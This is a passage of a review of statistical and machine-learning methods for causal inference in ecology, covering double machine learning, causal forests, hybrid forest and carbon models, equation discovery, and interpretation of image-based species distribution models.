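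They then reanalysed the behaviour of red squirrels in 12 parks in Obihiro, Japan, to find out whether feeding makes the animals less afraid of people. The response was how close a person could get before a squirrel fled, measured in standard deviations:

| Method | Estimated effect of feeding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | −1.12 | −2.07 to −0.18 |
| AIC | −1.00 | −2.05 to 0.05 |
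| LASSO | −0.79 | −1.89 to 0.22 |

Only the interval from propensity weighting excludes zero, but the three intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the data which estimate is best. The choice of confounders is also questionable. Ohkubo and colleagues adjusted for the number of visitors, reasoning that it could affect both feeding and the squirrels. But if tame squirrels attract visitors, the number of visitors is partly a result of the response, and adjusting for it could introduce bias.

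In *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, Nichols and Cooch (2025) defend prediction against critics such as Arif and MacNeil, but accept much of the criticism. They agree that searching through many covariates for the best predictors of a response yields no useful conclusions about causes, and is mainly good for suggesting hypotheses. They instead defend a practice in which researchers start from specific causal hypotheses, derive predictions from each, and compare these with observations. They particularly favour models of the rates that drive a population, such as survival, recruitment and local extinction.

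The disagreement is therefore about what counts as evidence for a causal hypothesis. Advocates of causal graphs interpret an estimate from observational data as causal only if the analyst has blocked the backdoor paths. Nichols and Cooch also count a successful prediction from a causal hypothesis as evidence.

The strength of that evidence depends on what the rival explanations predict. If fire reduces plant richness, there should be fewer species where fires are frequent. But the same pattern would appear if dry places simply have more fires and fewer plant species, so finding it does little to decide between the two explanations. If fire works by killing seedlings, though, seedling survival should drop just after a burn but not on similar unburned plots nearby, and dry climate alone would not explain that difference. A causal graph can help an ecologist find such a prediction, so the two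 approaches can be used together even though their advocates disagree.

In September 2025, an ecologist who signs as Lizzie raised a third objection, about experiments, in *The Desperation of Causal Inference in Ecology*. Lizzie had asked a student whether causal inference involves experiments at all, and the student was certain that it did not. Lizzie argues that ecologists adopt the new statistical methods for observational data too eagerly, as if they were saviours, and lose sight of uncertainty and of their ability to manipulate many of the things they study. Lizzie has no major objection to the methods themselves.

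The post gives the example of how warming changes when plants leaf and flower. Long-term records showed a larger effect per degree than experiments that heated plants with infrared lamps or small plastic greenhouses, and no statistical method removed the difference. Lizzie and colleagues collected new data and found two likely reasons: heating dried the soil, which delayed leaves and flowers, and researchers had overstated how much their equipment warmed the plants.

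An experiment can change more than one driver. Randomly choosing which plots to heat removes confounding by soil or climate, but heating also dries the soil, so the estimate combines the effects of warmth and drier soil. A graph could show this with an arrow from heating to soil moisture. Some readers who commented on the post defended graphs as a way to make assumptions explicit. One also pointed out that researchers the post criticises had written about causal inference in experiments.

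Causal graphs are still rare in at least one part of the field, despite the worry that they are taking over. *Let's DAG in* reviewed 245 recent articles in two animal behaviour journals and found a causal graph in only one article.

### Can a trained model separate correlated drivers?

Even with the right inputs, a model has to assign each effect to the correct driver, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that it will. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and only x₁ affects the response, with a coefficient of 1. A model that predicts 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ gives a fifth of the effect to the wrong driver. If the noise in the response has a standard deviation of 0.3, this mistake raises the mean squared error only from 0.090 to 0.098.

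Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, tested how often machine learning models make this kind of mistake, which they call causal spillover. They needed a measure that works for any model and corresponds to a regression coefficient, so they chose the average conditional effect. For driver k it is the average slope of the prediction over all n observations:

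ACEₖ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xₖ

They approximated each slope by raising the driver by a small amount h, leaving the other inputs unchanged, and dividing the change in the prediction by h. Because the step is finite, the measure also works for tree ensembles, whose exact slopes are zero almost everywhere.

If all effects are linear, the average conditional effect is the same as the regression coefficient. If effects are nonlinear, it depends on where the observations lie. In one of Pichler and Hartig's examples, the true slope was 2 below a threshold and 0 above it, and most observations were below. A neural network's unweighted average conditional effect was 1.95. When they gave more weight to values of the driver with few observations, it was 1.48, the same as the slope of a straight-line regression.

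In the main experiment, they simulated 1,000 observations at a time with five inputs:

y = 1.0 · x₁ + 0 · x₂ + 1.0 · x₃ + 0 · x₄ + 0 · x₅ + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. All the inputs were independent in one version of the simulation, while in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, so a model could easily attribute part of x₁'s effect to x₂. Pichler and Hartig repeated the simulation many times, training random forests, boosted regression trees, elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients) and neural networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. They used ordinary linear regression as a reference because it is unbiased when the effects are linear.

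Random forests underestimated the effects even when the inputs were independent. Boosted trees and elastic net did too, but less. With correlated inputs, spillover was strongest in random forests, followed by elastic net and then boosted trees. The neural networks gave nearly unbiased estimates with both independent and correlated inputs.

Random forests did worst because a tree often uses x₂ when x₁ is missing from the random subset of inputs at a split, and averaging hundreds of trees preserves these substitutions.

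The networks did well partly because Pichler and Hartig trained them without regularisation, the use of techniques that limit a model's flexibility to prevent overfitting. In practice, people usually use some regularisation. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, at a rate of 0.3, the bias returned and was similar to that of random forests and elastic net. They think dropout, like the random subsets in a forest, hides some of the inputs' effects during training, so that correlated inputs take them over.

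When the correlation between inputs was 0.99, even a network without dropout failed to separate their effects, although linear regression could. With strong correlation, networks also needed far more training to separate the effects than to predict well. Many analysts stop training once the error on held-out data stops falling, which may be too early to separate the effects.

### Small samples and a changed world

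Many ecological data sets have fewer than 1,000 observations and more than five inputs. Pichler and Hartig therefore ran further simulations with 100 inputs and 50, 100 or 600 observations. The inputs were weakly correlated on average. One had an effect of 1, another had no effect, and the effects of the remaining 98 were evenly spaced between 0 and 1.

All machine learning methods underestimated the effect whose true size was 1, and the bias was larger in smaller samples. Elastic net and neural networks had the smallest bias and random forests the largest. All methods estimated the zero effect with little bias. Ordinary regression was unbiased with 600 observations, but it can't estimate 100 separate effects from 50 observations.

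Pichler and Hartig also used these simulations to test whether an analyst should choose a model's settings differently for prediction and for estimating effects. They tried 1,000 random combinations of settings for each method and recorded the errors in the predictions and in the estimated effects. The best settings for the two purposes differed. In random forests, for example, the number of inputs available at each split affected the two errors differently. Models tuned for estimation had lower errors on average, but the difference was not large, which is fortunate because nobody knows the true effects in real data, so an analyst can tune only for prediction.

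Pichler and Hartig then simulated a case in which the relationships between the inputs change. One set of models predicted lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume, which was a collider. Another set left out lung volume. Smoking and diet were correlated because money problems, which were not an input, influenced both. Pichler and Hartig trained both sets of models on a simulated observational study, then tested them on another such study and on a simulated controlled trial, where lung volume and money problems no longer varied with smoking and diet.

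On the second observational study, the models with lung volume predicted slightly better. In the trial, the models without it predicted better, because their estimates of the effect of smoking were less biased. An ecologist faces a similar change when she uses a survey to predict the result of a new burning policy. Managers would decide how often each place burns, so fire would no longer follow rainfall as it did in the survey. Testing the model on held-out plots from the same survey would not reveal the problem.

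The simulations are good evidence that a neural network can adjust for a correlated driver, but they cover a favourable case. Apart from a supplementary test with one interaction and the small threshold example, all the effects were linear, and an ecologist who knew that would do better to use linear regression. Neural networks are useful when the shape of an effect is unknown, and these tests provide little information about that case. Pichler and Hartig also assumed that the causal graph was known, so the experiments measure how well a model adjusts for the right variables, not whether ecologists can identify them. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* is a preprint, and its only version so far is from June 2023.

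### Double machine learning

Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, argues that standard predictive models can't support this type of causal inference and that it requires models built for the purpose. Pichler and Hartig's networks show that a standard model can sometimes give the right answer, but without a guarantee. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2018, provides one under stated conditions. In its simplest form it assumes that

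y = θ · t + g(c) + noise

where t is the driver, c stands for the confounders, g can have any shape, and θ is the effect to estimate. The steps are:

1. Train a model to predict the response from the confounders alone.
2. Train another model to predict the driver from the confounders alone.
3. Subtract both sets of predictions from the observed values, leaving the parts of the response and the driver that the confounders do not explain.
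4. Regress the remaining part of the response on the remaining part of the driver. The slope is the estimate of θ.

In the fire example, the analyst predicts fire and species richness from rainfall, then subtracts each prediction from the observed value. She then checks whether places that burn more than predicted also have fewer species than predicted. If the predictions are perfect, the slope relating the richness differences to the fire differences is −1, the true total effect.

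Real models predict imperfectly, and regularisation typically makes them underestimate effects. Suppose each model captures only 80% of the effect of rainfall. Double machine learning then gives −1.12. A simpler method, which subtracts 80% of rainfall's direct contribution from richness and regresses the remainder on fire, gives −1.30. If the models capture 90%, the estimates are −1.03 and −1.15. Halving the models' errors therefore halves the error of the simpler method but cuts the error of double machine learning to about a quarter, because that error depends on the product of the two models' errors.

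*Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, a textbook chapter, calls this insensitivity to small errors orthogonality. The method also needs cross-fitting, in which each plot's predictions come from models trained on other plots. Otherwise a flexible model could fit the noise in a plot's own richness and remove part of the effect of fire along with it.

Double machine learning has already reached research on carbon fluxes. Ecologists often describe the respiration of an ecosystem as

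respiration = R_b · Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

where T is temperature, T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, R_b is the respiration at that temperature, and Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration rises with 10 °C of warming. R_b depends on conditions such as sunlight, which also vary with temperature, so a neural network trained to predict R_b can absorb part of the temperature effect. Taking logarithms turns the equation into the form above, with log Q₁₀ as the effect θ. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, found that this approach estimated Q₁₀ better than neural networks that learned everything in one step, whose regularisation biased the result.

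### Causal forests

A single number for the effect of fire may be of little use to a manager if burning helps wet grassland and harms dry grassland. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, introduced causal forests to estimate how an effect varies. An ordinary tree groups plots with similar richness, whereas a causal tree looks for groups that differ in the effect of the treatment. Within each final group, it compares treated and untreated plots as if they came from a small experiment:

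effect in the group = mean richness of burned plots − mean richness of unburned plots

If the burned plots in a group average 24 species and the unburned ones 21, the estimated effect of burning in that group is +3 species. The forest model averages the estimates of many decision trees to get an effect for each set of conditions.

A tree that searches for groups with large differences will find some by chance. To prevent this from inflating the estimates, causal trees are "honest", meaning the algorithm uses some plots to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects. Honesty also allows Wager and Athey to derive confidence intervals, which ordinary random forests lack.

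Pichler and Hartig train one model on the driver and confounders together. They regard double machine learning as the method most similar to theirs, but consider their own easier to implement and understand. They did not test it against either alternative. It is still unclear which method gives the smallest error on typical ecological data.

All three methods can adjust only for what the ecologist has measured and chosen to include. If the burned plots within a group are on poorer soil than the unburned ones and nobody recorded the soil, a causal forest's estimate of the effect of fire will include the effect of the soil. Adding more plots from the same survey would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

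## Neural networks inside ecological process models

Ecologists sometimes know more about a system than a causal graph can show. A forester knows that the number of trees next year will be this year's number minus deaths plus new saplings, whatever the soil or climate. Process models consist of equations like this one and simulate an ecosystem step by step. Usually at least one of the equations is little more than an educated guess. A hybrid model keeps the equations that ecologists trust and replaces one they don't trust with a neural network. The network's output is a quantity with biological meaning, such as a growth rate, even if nobody has measured it directly.

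### One unknown term in a known equation

Predators and prey make a simple example. In the classic Lotka–Volterra equations, the numbers of prey x and predators y change at the rates

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = γxy − δy

where αx is the growth of the prey, δy is the deaths of predators, and the two xy terms describe predation. *Scientific machine learning in ecological systems* (2024) keeps the growth and death terms and replaces the predation terms with two networks:

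dx/dt = αx − N₁(x, y)
dy/dt = N₂(x, y) − δy

The analyst then fits the whole system at once:

1. Simulate both populations forward with the networks' current weights.
2. Compare the simulated populations with the observed ones.
3. Pass the error back through the equations to the networks, and correct their weights.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling.
5. Feed the trained networks a range of prey and predator numbers and plot their output.

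The plot shows, for example, whether the number of prey killed rises in proportion to the number of prey available or levels off because the predators are full.

The network can learn a quantity that nobody observed, such as the number of hares taken by predators. Suppose the model assumes that 100 hares would increase by 50% in a year without predators, and a survey the next year finds 120. The network then learns to output 30, the difference between the expected 150 hares and the 120 counted. If the hares' real growth rate is 40%, predators took only 20, but the model still reproduces the count of 120 exactly because the network's error compensates for the error in the growth term.

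### A forest model with a learned growth rate

Pichler and Käber applied the idea to whole forests in *Inferring processes within dynamic forest models using hybrid modeling*. Their Forest-Informed Neural Network, or FINN, builds on the forest gap models that ecologists have used since the 1970s. It groups trees on a small patch of forest into cohorts, each with one species and one trunk diameter. In every time step, it works through four processes:

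1. **Competition:** For each cohort, FINN adds up the trunk area of all taller trees, weighted by how much shade each species casts, to estimate how much light gets through.
2. **Growth:** It multiplies the cohort's diameter by 1 + g, where g is the growth rate.
3. **Mortality:** Some trees die, with a probability that depends on their light, size, growth and environment.
4. **Regeneration:** New saplings appear, depending on the environment and the light at the forest floor.

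In the purely process-based version, the growth rate is a product of three factors:

g = light factor × size factor × environment factor

The light factor follows a rescaled sigmoid that is 0 in darkness and 1 in full light. The size factor shrinks as the trunk gets thicker. The hybrid version replaces the whole product with a network that has two hidden layers of 50 units:

g = network(diameter, number of trees, light, species, environment)

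This leaves open whether the effects multiply and what shape each one has.

Training adjusts the network and the parameters of the other processes together to match six observed quantities: total trunk area, number of trees, average diameter, growth, mortality and regeneration. Backpropagation requires every step to have a usable slope, so the model contains no abrupt switches. To determine whether a neighbouring tree is taller, for example, the model uses a very steep sigmoid that gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

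Pichler and Käber first tested FINN on a simulated forest with one species at 20 sites along an environmental gradient. Growth followed a quadratic curve that peaked at intermediate conditions. They used part of the simulation to fit the hybrid and a process version that wrongly assumed a linear effect of the environment. The hybrid recovered this curve, while the linear version missed it and also predicted tree numbers, growth and mortality less well.

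The test favoured the hybrid model because its other equations had the right form and the competing model was deliberately misspecified. An ecologist who suspected a hump-shaped response could have added a squared term instead of using a network, but the hybrid can capture the hump even if no one suspected it beforehand.

### Results from Barro Colorado Island

The real data came from a 50-hectare plot of tropical forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where researchers carried out seven censuses between 1985 and 2015. Pichler and Käber sorted 281 species into five groups by how they grow, survive and reproduce. They divided the plot into spatial blocks, assigned the blocks to five sets, and predicted each set with a model trained on the other four. Keeping whole blocks together makes it harder for a model to score well just because neighbouring patches are alike.

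Accuracy was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the observations in exactly the right order. For growth rate, it was about 0.5 in the process version and about 0.9 in the hybrid. Both versions predicted trunk area and tree numbers well. An ordinary network with no process equations was also trained to predict each census from the one before. It was slightly better than the process version for growth but worse for trunk area and tree numbers.

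The network may not account for all of the increase from 0.5 to 0.9. Pichler and Käber weighted growth errors ten times as heavily in the hybrid as in the process version, because they found that this helped training converge. A fairer comparison would give growth the same weight in both. The correlations were also lower within single groups than across all five, so part of the score comes from distinguishing fast-growing groups from slow ones. The held-out blocks come from the same 50 hectares and years as the training data, so the test gives little evidence of how well the hybrid would work in other forests or climates.

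Pichler and Käber also simulated 600 years with both models. In the hybrid, the five groups followed a plausible succession and settled into a mixture similar to the real plot's. The process model simulated the short-lived breeders, small trees with high mortality, poorly and ended with an implausible forest.

### Growth in deep shade: discovery or artefact?

Pichler and Käber plotted the network's accumulated local effects to see what it had learned about light. Growth rose almost in a straight line with light in all five groups, whereas in the process version it levelled off. The process version could not have produced a straight line, because its formula is always curved. For example, a species with a light requirement of 0.1 reaches 98% of its full growth at half light, regardless of the data.

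In the hybrid, fast growers and short-lived breeders also grew with almost no light, which conflicts with the standard assumption that trees do not grow in darkness. Pichler and Käber find the curve for short-lived breeders believable, because this group does persist under closed canopies in the field, but they call the curve for fast growers an artefact of extrapolation. Fast growers in the model die quickly in deep shade, so their growth there hardly affects any prediction, and training barely corrects it. The network's final step is also an exponential, so growth can get close to zero but never reach it.

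The straight line is more interesting, because it covers the whole range of light and differs from the shape used in most forest models. One reason to be careful with it is that the network used dropout, which in Pichler and Hartig's simulations caused part of an input's effect to be attributed to other inputs correlated with it. In FINN, taller trees have thicker trunks and get more light, so part of the effect of size may appear in the curve for light.

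The other reason is that errors in one process can compensate for errors in another. Suppose a sapling has to survive until its trunk is 10 cm thick. If that takes 10 years and 10% of saplings die each year, 35% survive. The same share survives if it takes 20 years and about 5% die each year. Someone who counts only the large trees therefore can't tell fast growth with high mortality from slow growth with low mortality.

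This seems to have affected the process version. It estimated that larger trees among the short-lived breeders die less often, whereas the hybrid estimated that they die more often, which fits what field researchers know about this group. The rigid growth formula had apparently given the process version's mortality estimate the wrong sign. That is evidence for the hybrid, but Pichler and Käber say it is unclear whether the hybrid's compensating errors became smaller or merely moved elsewhere.

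The model was trained on observed growth and mortality rates, which limit how far the two can trade off. But these rates were averages for each group at each site, so they contain little information about the few trees that grow fast in deep shade. For now, the straight line is best treated as a hypothesis. Measuring the growth of individual trees in known light would test it directly. In *Hybrid Forest Models*, Käber and Pichler (2026) say they want to try FINN over larger areas with more environmental variation. Their R package, described on FINNverse's page *Forest Informed Neural Networks (FINN)*, already includes an example using US forest inventory data.

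### Different mechanisms, same predictions

Equifinality means that different versions of a model reproduce the observations equally well. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives an example from the water cycle. Water leaves the land both through plants and by evaporating from surfaces, but the observations constrain only the total. A network trained on the total can therefore split it in many ways without losing accuracy.

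The respiration equation from the discussion of double machine learning, R_b · Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10), has the same weakness. Cohrs and colleagues show that a flexible network for the base rate R_b can absorb any error in Q₁₀. Suppose the true base rate is 2 at every temperature, the true Q₁₀ is 1.5, and T_ref is 15 °C. If training settles on a Q₁₀ of 2 instead, the model can still match every observation:

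| Temperature | True respiration | Base rate the network must learn if Q₁₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 15 °C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 25 °C | 3.00 | 1.50 |

An ecologist who plotted the learned base rate would conclude that the base rate falls steeply with warming, although the true rate does not change. More data of the same kind would not correct this error.

One remedy is to constrain the unobserved quantities with existing knowledge. *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover* (2026) does this for soil, where a hybrid model has to track active and dormant microbes without direct measurements of either. The model could not learn realistic microbial dynamics with an ordinary error measure. Adding penalties based on ecological theory and published data reduced the equifinality and kept the unobserved quantities realistic.

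### Making the learned relationships readable

FINN's network is still a black box, which an ecologist has to examine with response curves. Fan and colleagues wanted the learned part of their model to be directly readable. Their Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN) has three parts. The first predicts the hidden parameters of a process model from environmental drivers, the second keeps those parameters within plausible limits, and the third is the process model itself, which uses fixed equations to turn the parameters into a prediction.

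The first part is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. An ordinary network has a single weight on each connection, but here each connection has a flexible curve, φ. With one layer, a hidden parameter p is

p = b + φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

so the ecologist can plot each curve and see exactly how each driver affects the parameter. A second layer adds curves of these sums, which allows interactions but makes the model harder to read.

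Even a sum of curves is hard to interpret if every driver has one. Training therefore adds penalties to the prediction error. Some of them favour models in which a few connections do most of the work, and push the rest towards zero. Another favours smooth curves. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the numbers that set the height of a curve along its range, this penalty is

Σᵢ [ (cᵢ₊₂ − cᵢ₊₁) − (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ) ]²

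It is zero when the heights change by equal steps, as on a straight line, and grows as the curve bends.

How a model enforces the limits also affects how easy it is to interpret. An ordinary sigmoid would keep a parameter within its limits but bend every relationship, so the first part would output a curve even where the relationship was linear. Fan and colleagues instead use a function that is linear between the limits and constant beyond them.

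ScIReN was tested on respiration data simulated from real weather records from Neustift, Austria. The true base rate depended on sunlight and on how fast sunlight was changing, but not on temperature. Because temperature and sunlight are strongly correlated, a network could easily attribute sunlight's effect to temperature. In a second version, the base rate followed a V shape. A third test used soil carbon data simulated by a model that tracks 140 carbon pools at each site. Of the 40 possible relationships between ten environmental drivers and four of the model's parameters, 8 were real.

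The table compares ScIReN with a hybrid that uses an ordinary network but has the same process equations and limits. It shows the R² for the observed quantity and for the hidden parameters, which neither model saw in training:

| Simulated test | Ordinary network, observed | Ordinary network, hidden | ScIReN, observed | ScIReN, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration, straight-line base rate | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
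| Respiration, V-shaped base rate | 0.961 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Soil carbon | 0.995 | 0.721 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The two models predict respiration equally well, so a researcher could not tell from accuracy alone that one of them has the hidden part slightly wrong. The error in the hidden part can be much larger. In the V-shaped test, the ordinary network with a smooth constraint had an R² of 0.948 for respiration but −0.265 for the base rate, which is worse than guessing the average everywhere.

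The method relies heavily on its preference for few drivers. In the V-shaped test, Fan and colleagues removed one of the penalties that encourage it. The R² for respiration hardly changed, at 0.961, but for the base rate it fell from 0.999 to 0.875, as the model began to use correlated drivers. The main weakness of the evidence is that the simulated relationships were few and mostly simple, which is what the penalties favour. If soil carbon depended a little on all ten drivers, the same penalties could remove real effects.

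On real soil carbon measurements from 1,018 US sites, ScIReN with one layer had an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.59 for the hybrid with an ordinary network and 0.55 for a network without process equations. The scores varied too much between data splits to separate the three models. ScIReN's curves suggest that carbon moves down through the soil faster in warmer places and decomposes faster where plants add more of it. Fan and colleagues point out that both patterns agree with established knowledge. Nobody has measured the parameters at these sites, so the agreement is encouraging but can't confirm the shape of any curve. The results also depend somewhat on the starting weights and settings.

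### Learning population dynamics from time series

Some ecologists have so little confidence in the usual equations that they replace almost all of them. A neural differential equation uses a network for the entire rate of change. For a population of size Nᵢ that lives with other species, this can be

dNᵢ/dt = rᵢ(N₁, N₂, …) · Nᵢ

where the network rᵢ gives the growth rate per individual. The only ecological structure left is that growth is proportional to the number of individuals already there. The slope of rᵢ with respect to Nⱼ shows how species j affects species i, and it can change as the populations change.

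Re-simulating the system after every weight update is slow. Bonnaffé and Coulson (2022), in *Fast fitting of neural ordinary differential equations by Bayesian neural gradient matching*, avoid this by first fitting a smooth curve to each population over time and taking its slope. They then train the networks to predict those slopes from the population sizes, which takes a few seconds per fit. To find out which species matters most, they multiply each species' effect by how fast that species' population is changing, because even a species with a strong effect explains none of the fluctuations if its numbers stay constant.

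In a simulated food chain of three species, the method recovered both the straight-line and the curved interactions closely. Bonnaffé and Coulson then turned to a real laboratory system with algae, a single-celled flagellate that eats the algae, and a rotifer (a microscopic animal) that eats both. Other researchers had grown it three times under virtually identical conditions, so a real interaction should show up each time. These are the average effects on growth rate:

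| Effect | Culture A | Culture B | Culture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotifer on algae | −1.41 | −1.13 | −2.31 |
| Algae on rotifer | 2.84 | 0.87 | 2.46 |
| Rotifer on flagellate | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.72 |
| Flagellate on algae | −0.85 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| Algae on flagellate | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

The three interactions that involve the rotifer have the same sign in every culture, although the effect of algae on the rotifer varies threefold. The flagellate's effect on the algae differs in sign between cultures. Since flagellates eat algae, the positive value in culture C is almost certainly wrong. The series had only 40 to 66 time points, and the networks explained between 29% and 94% of the variation in growth rates.

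An ecologist who had only culture C might have reported that flagellates help algae grow. Field ecologists nearly always have a single time series, such as the 90 years of Canadian hare and lynx pelts that Bonnaffé and Coulson also analysed. Their replicated test is therefore unusually informative, and it supports trusting only the strongest interactions.

A network can also fit counting errors as if they were real changes in a population. *Recovering complex ecological dynamics from time series using state-space universal dynamic equations* (2024) addresses this with one model for how the populations change and another for how the counts differ from the true numbers. Missing drivers are harder to account for. Watson (2026) used a network inside population equations to detect an unobserved change that was pushing a harvested population towards an abrupt shift, but so far only in simulated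 data.

### Searching for the equation itself

A network's output is a curve, and many ecologists would rather have a formula. Equation discovery searches for one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes two main approaches. Symbolic regression builds candidate formulas and does not fix their form in advance. Sparse identification starts from a library of possible terms and assumes that only a few belong in the equation:

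dN/dt = w₁ · N + w₂ · N² + w₃ · NP + …

Here N could be an insect and P a virus that infects it. The method estimates the weights and sets most of them to zero.

The left-hand side is a rate of change, which is hard to estimate from noisy counts. If two daily counts each have a typical error of 5 animals, their difference has a typical error of about 7, which can easily hide a real change of 2. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) notes that errors in these estimated rates introduce bias and spurious correlations, which badly affect most methods.

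The weak form of the equation avoids the problem. The analyst picks a smooth function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window, multiplies both sides by it, and integrates over the window. Integration by parts then gives

−∫ φ′(t) · N(t) dt = Σₖ wₖ ∫ φ(t) · termₖ(t) dt

The derivative now falls on φ, which the analyst knows exactly, and the integrals average out much of the noise in N.

Messenger, Dwyer and Dukic (2024), in *Weak-Form Inference for Hybrid Dynamical Systems in Ecology*, applied this method to the spongy moth, a forest pest whose outbreaks often end in a virus epidemic. "Hybrid" here means that the model combines two time scales, not that it includes a neural network. The virus spreads among caterpillars from day to day, and the surviving moths lay next year's eggs. The method searches for equations for both time scales at once, using a library of 562 terms. Each term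 can be included or left out, so there are 2⁵⁶² possible models, too many to fit one by one. The search therefore discards terms in stages, which takes about 30 seconds on a laptop.

In their simulations, data from 18 nonconsecutive generations were enough to predict outbreaks accurately for 40 generations or more. This shows that the method can find a good model when the data come from equations that its library covers. A real forest may follow a rule that is not in the library, and the search would then approximate it with the wrong terms. The resulting equation would still look like a law of nature, so it warrants as much scepticism as a response curve from a neural network.

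### When the process model only guides the network

In all the hybrid models above, the network supplies part of the process model. Wesselkamp, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Process‐Informed Neural Networks*, compared five designs in which the process model mostly serves to guide a network that makes the final prediction:

- **Bias correction:** The network takes the process model's outputs as its inputs and corrects them.
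- **Parallel physics:** The network predicts what to add to the process model's prediction.
- **Physics regularisation:** The network predicts from the drivers, with a penalty for straying from the process model.
- **Domain adaptation:** The network trains on data simulated by the process model, then on real observations.
- **Physics embedding:** One network sets the process model's parameters, and another corrects its output.

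They predicted a forest's daily carbon uptake through photosynthesis, using the process model PRELES and data from five European forests. They always tested the models on the year 2008 at Hyytiälä in Finland. In the easiest task, where the models had trained on other years at Hyytiälä, only parallel physics beat an ordinary network. When the models had trained only on the other four forests, bias correction did best with daily data and physics embedding did best with weekly data. Physics embedding also did best when both the forest and the year were new, though the differences there were small compared with the uncertainty.

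Process knowledge thus seems to help a neural network most when data are few and the network is predicting for an unfamiliar place. Adding this knowledge to a network does not replace a good process model. In a separate simulation with nine observations of a prey population, parallel physics did better than an ordinary network but worse than the process model alone, even when that model had the wrong feeding equation.

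For learning about drivers, these designs are harder to interpret than FINN or ScIReN. In parallel physics, the network's own curve describes the errors of PRELES rather than the forest. Physics regularisation mixes the two sources. If y is the observed value, p the process model's prediction and ŷ the network's prediction, training minimises

(y − ŷ)² + λ(p − ŷ)²

and the best compromise is ŷ = (y + λp)/(1 + λ). Suppose carbon uptake rises by 4 units between dull and bright days, but the process model predicts a rise of 2. With λ = 1, the network learns a rise of 3. If its curve resembles the process model's, this is partly because training pulled it there, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the process model is right. Physics embedding has a different problem: its second network can correct the output even when the parameters are wrong, so the parameters need not mean what their names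 suggest.

Wesselkamp and colleagues compared response curves to look for faults in PRELES. The parallel network weakened the effect of rain, and they suggest that PRELES may be too sensitive to rain for general use in different forests. But they also report that the process-informed networks as a whole responded more strongly to rain than PRELES did. They caution that their analysis cannot establish that PRELES is wrong without further tests.

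## Networks that predict from images and mixed data

The hybrid models above take named inputs such as light and rain, so an ecologist can vary one input and plot the result. Many newer species distribution models use satellite or drone images. An image is a grid of brightness values, and no single pixel corresponds to a driver such as temperature or canopy height.

Some models use images only indirectly. In *OCELOT*, van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 2 billion records of 100,000 species and other taxa. It predicts which of these taxa an observer is likely to record at a given location. Its inputs are the coordinates and an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that another network, AlphaEarth Foundations, computes from satellite data. In tests on large regions kept out of training, the embedding improved predictions by 51% over coordinates alone. But the numbers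 in the embedding have labels like A38 instead of the names of drivers.

The embedding contains information about familiar drivers. According to *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026), the 64 numbers together reproduce 14 of 26 environmental variables with an R² above 0.90, and reach about 0.97 for temperature and elevation. However, individual numbers do not match individual drivers. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) reports that A38 correlates at −0.72 with a moisture index and at 0.68 with a bare-soil index. A partial dependence curve for A38 would therefore mix the effects of moisture and bare soil. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits embeddings into features that each match far fewer kinds of concept, but concludes that the two uses it tested are too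 unreliable for practice.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual way to explain an image model's prediction is with a heatmap of the pixels or regions that most affected it. In *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) recommend heatmaps for checking, for example, whether a model that detects animals responds to the animal or to the background. A heatmap is enough for this check because it only requires knowing which parts of the image affected the prediction.

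A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but not which driver was responsible. If it highlights a row of trees, the network may have responded to their height, their shade or the damp ditch beneath them, all of which occupy the same pixels. De la Brosse and colleagues add that heatmaps explain one prediction at a time, whereas ecologists need general explanations.

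### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2018, called testing with concept activation vectors. The ecologist chooses a concept, such as woodland, and defines it with example images. De la Brosse and colleagues applied a more robust version to species distribution models, which works as follows:

1. Collect small images, or patches, that show the concept, along with random patches from the same landscapes.
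2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the values of the hidden units in one layer.
3. Average these values over the concept patches and over the random patches, then subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each image of a place where the species is present, compute the gradient of the network's presence score, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each hidden unit. Scale it to a length of 1 too.
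5. Multiply the gradient and v unit by unit and add up the products.
6. Calculate the share of images for which this sum is positive. This share is the concept's score.

The sum in step 5 is the image's sensitivity to the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the set of hidden values for image x, and h turns them into the presence score. If S is positive, moving the hidden values slightly towards "woodland" raises the presence score. A concept score above 0.5 means that this happens in most of the images.

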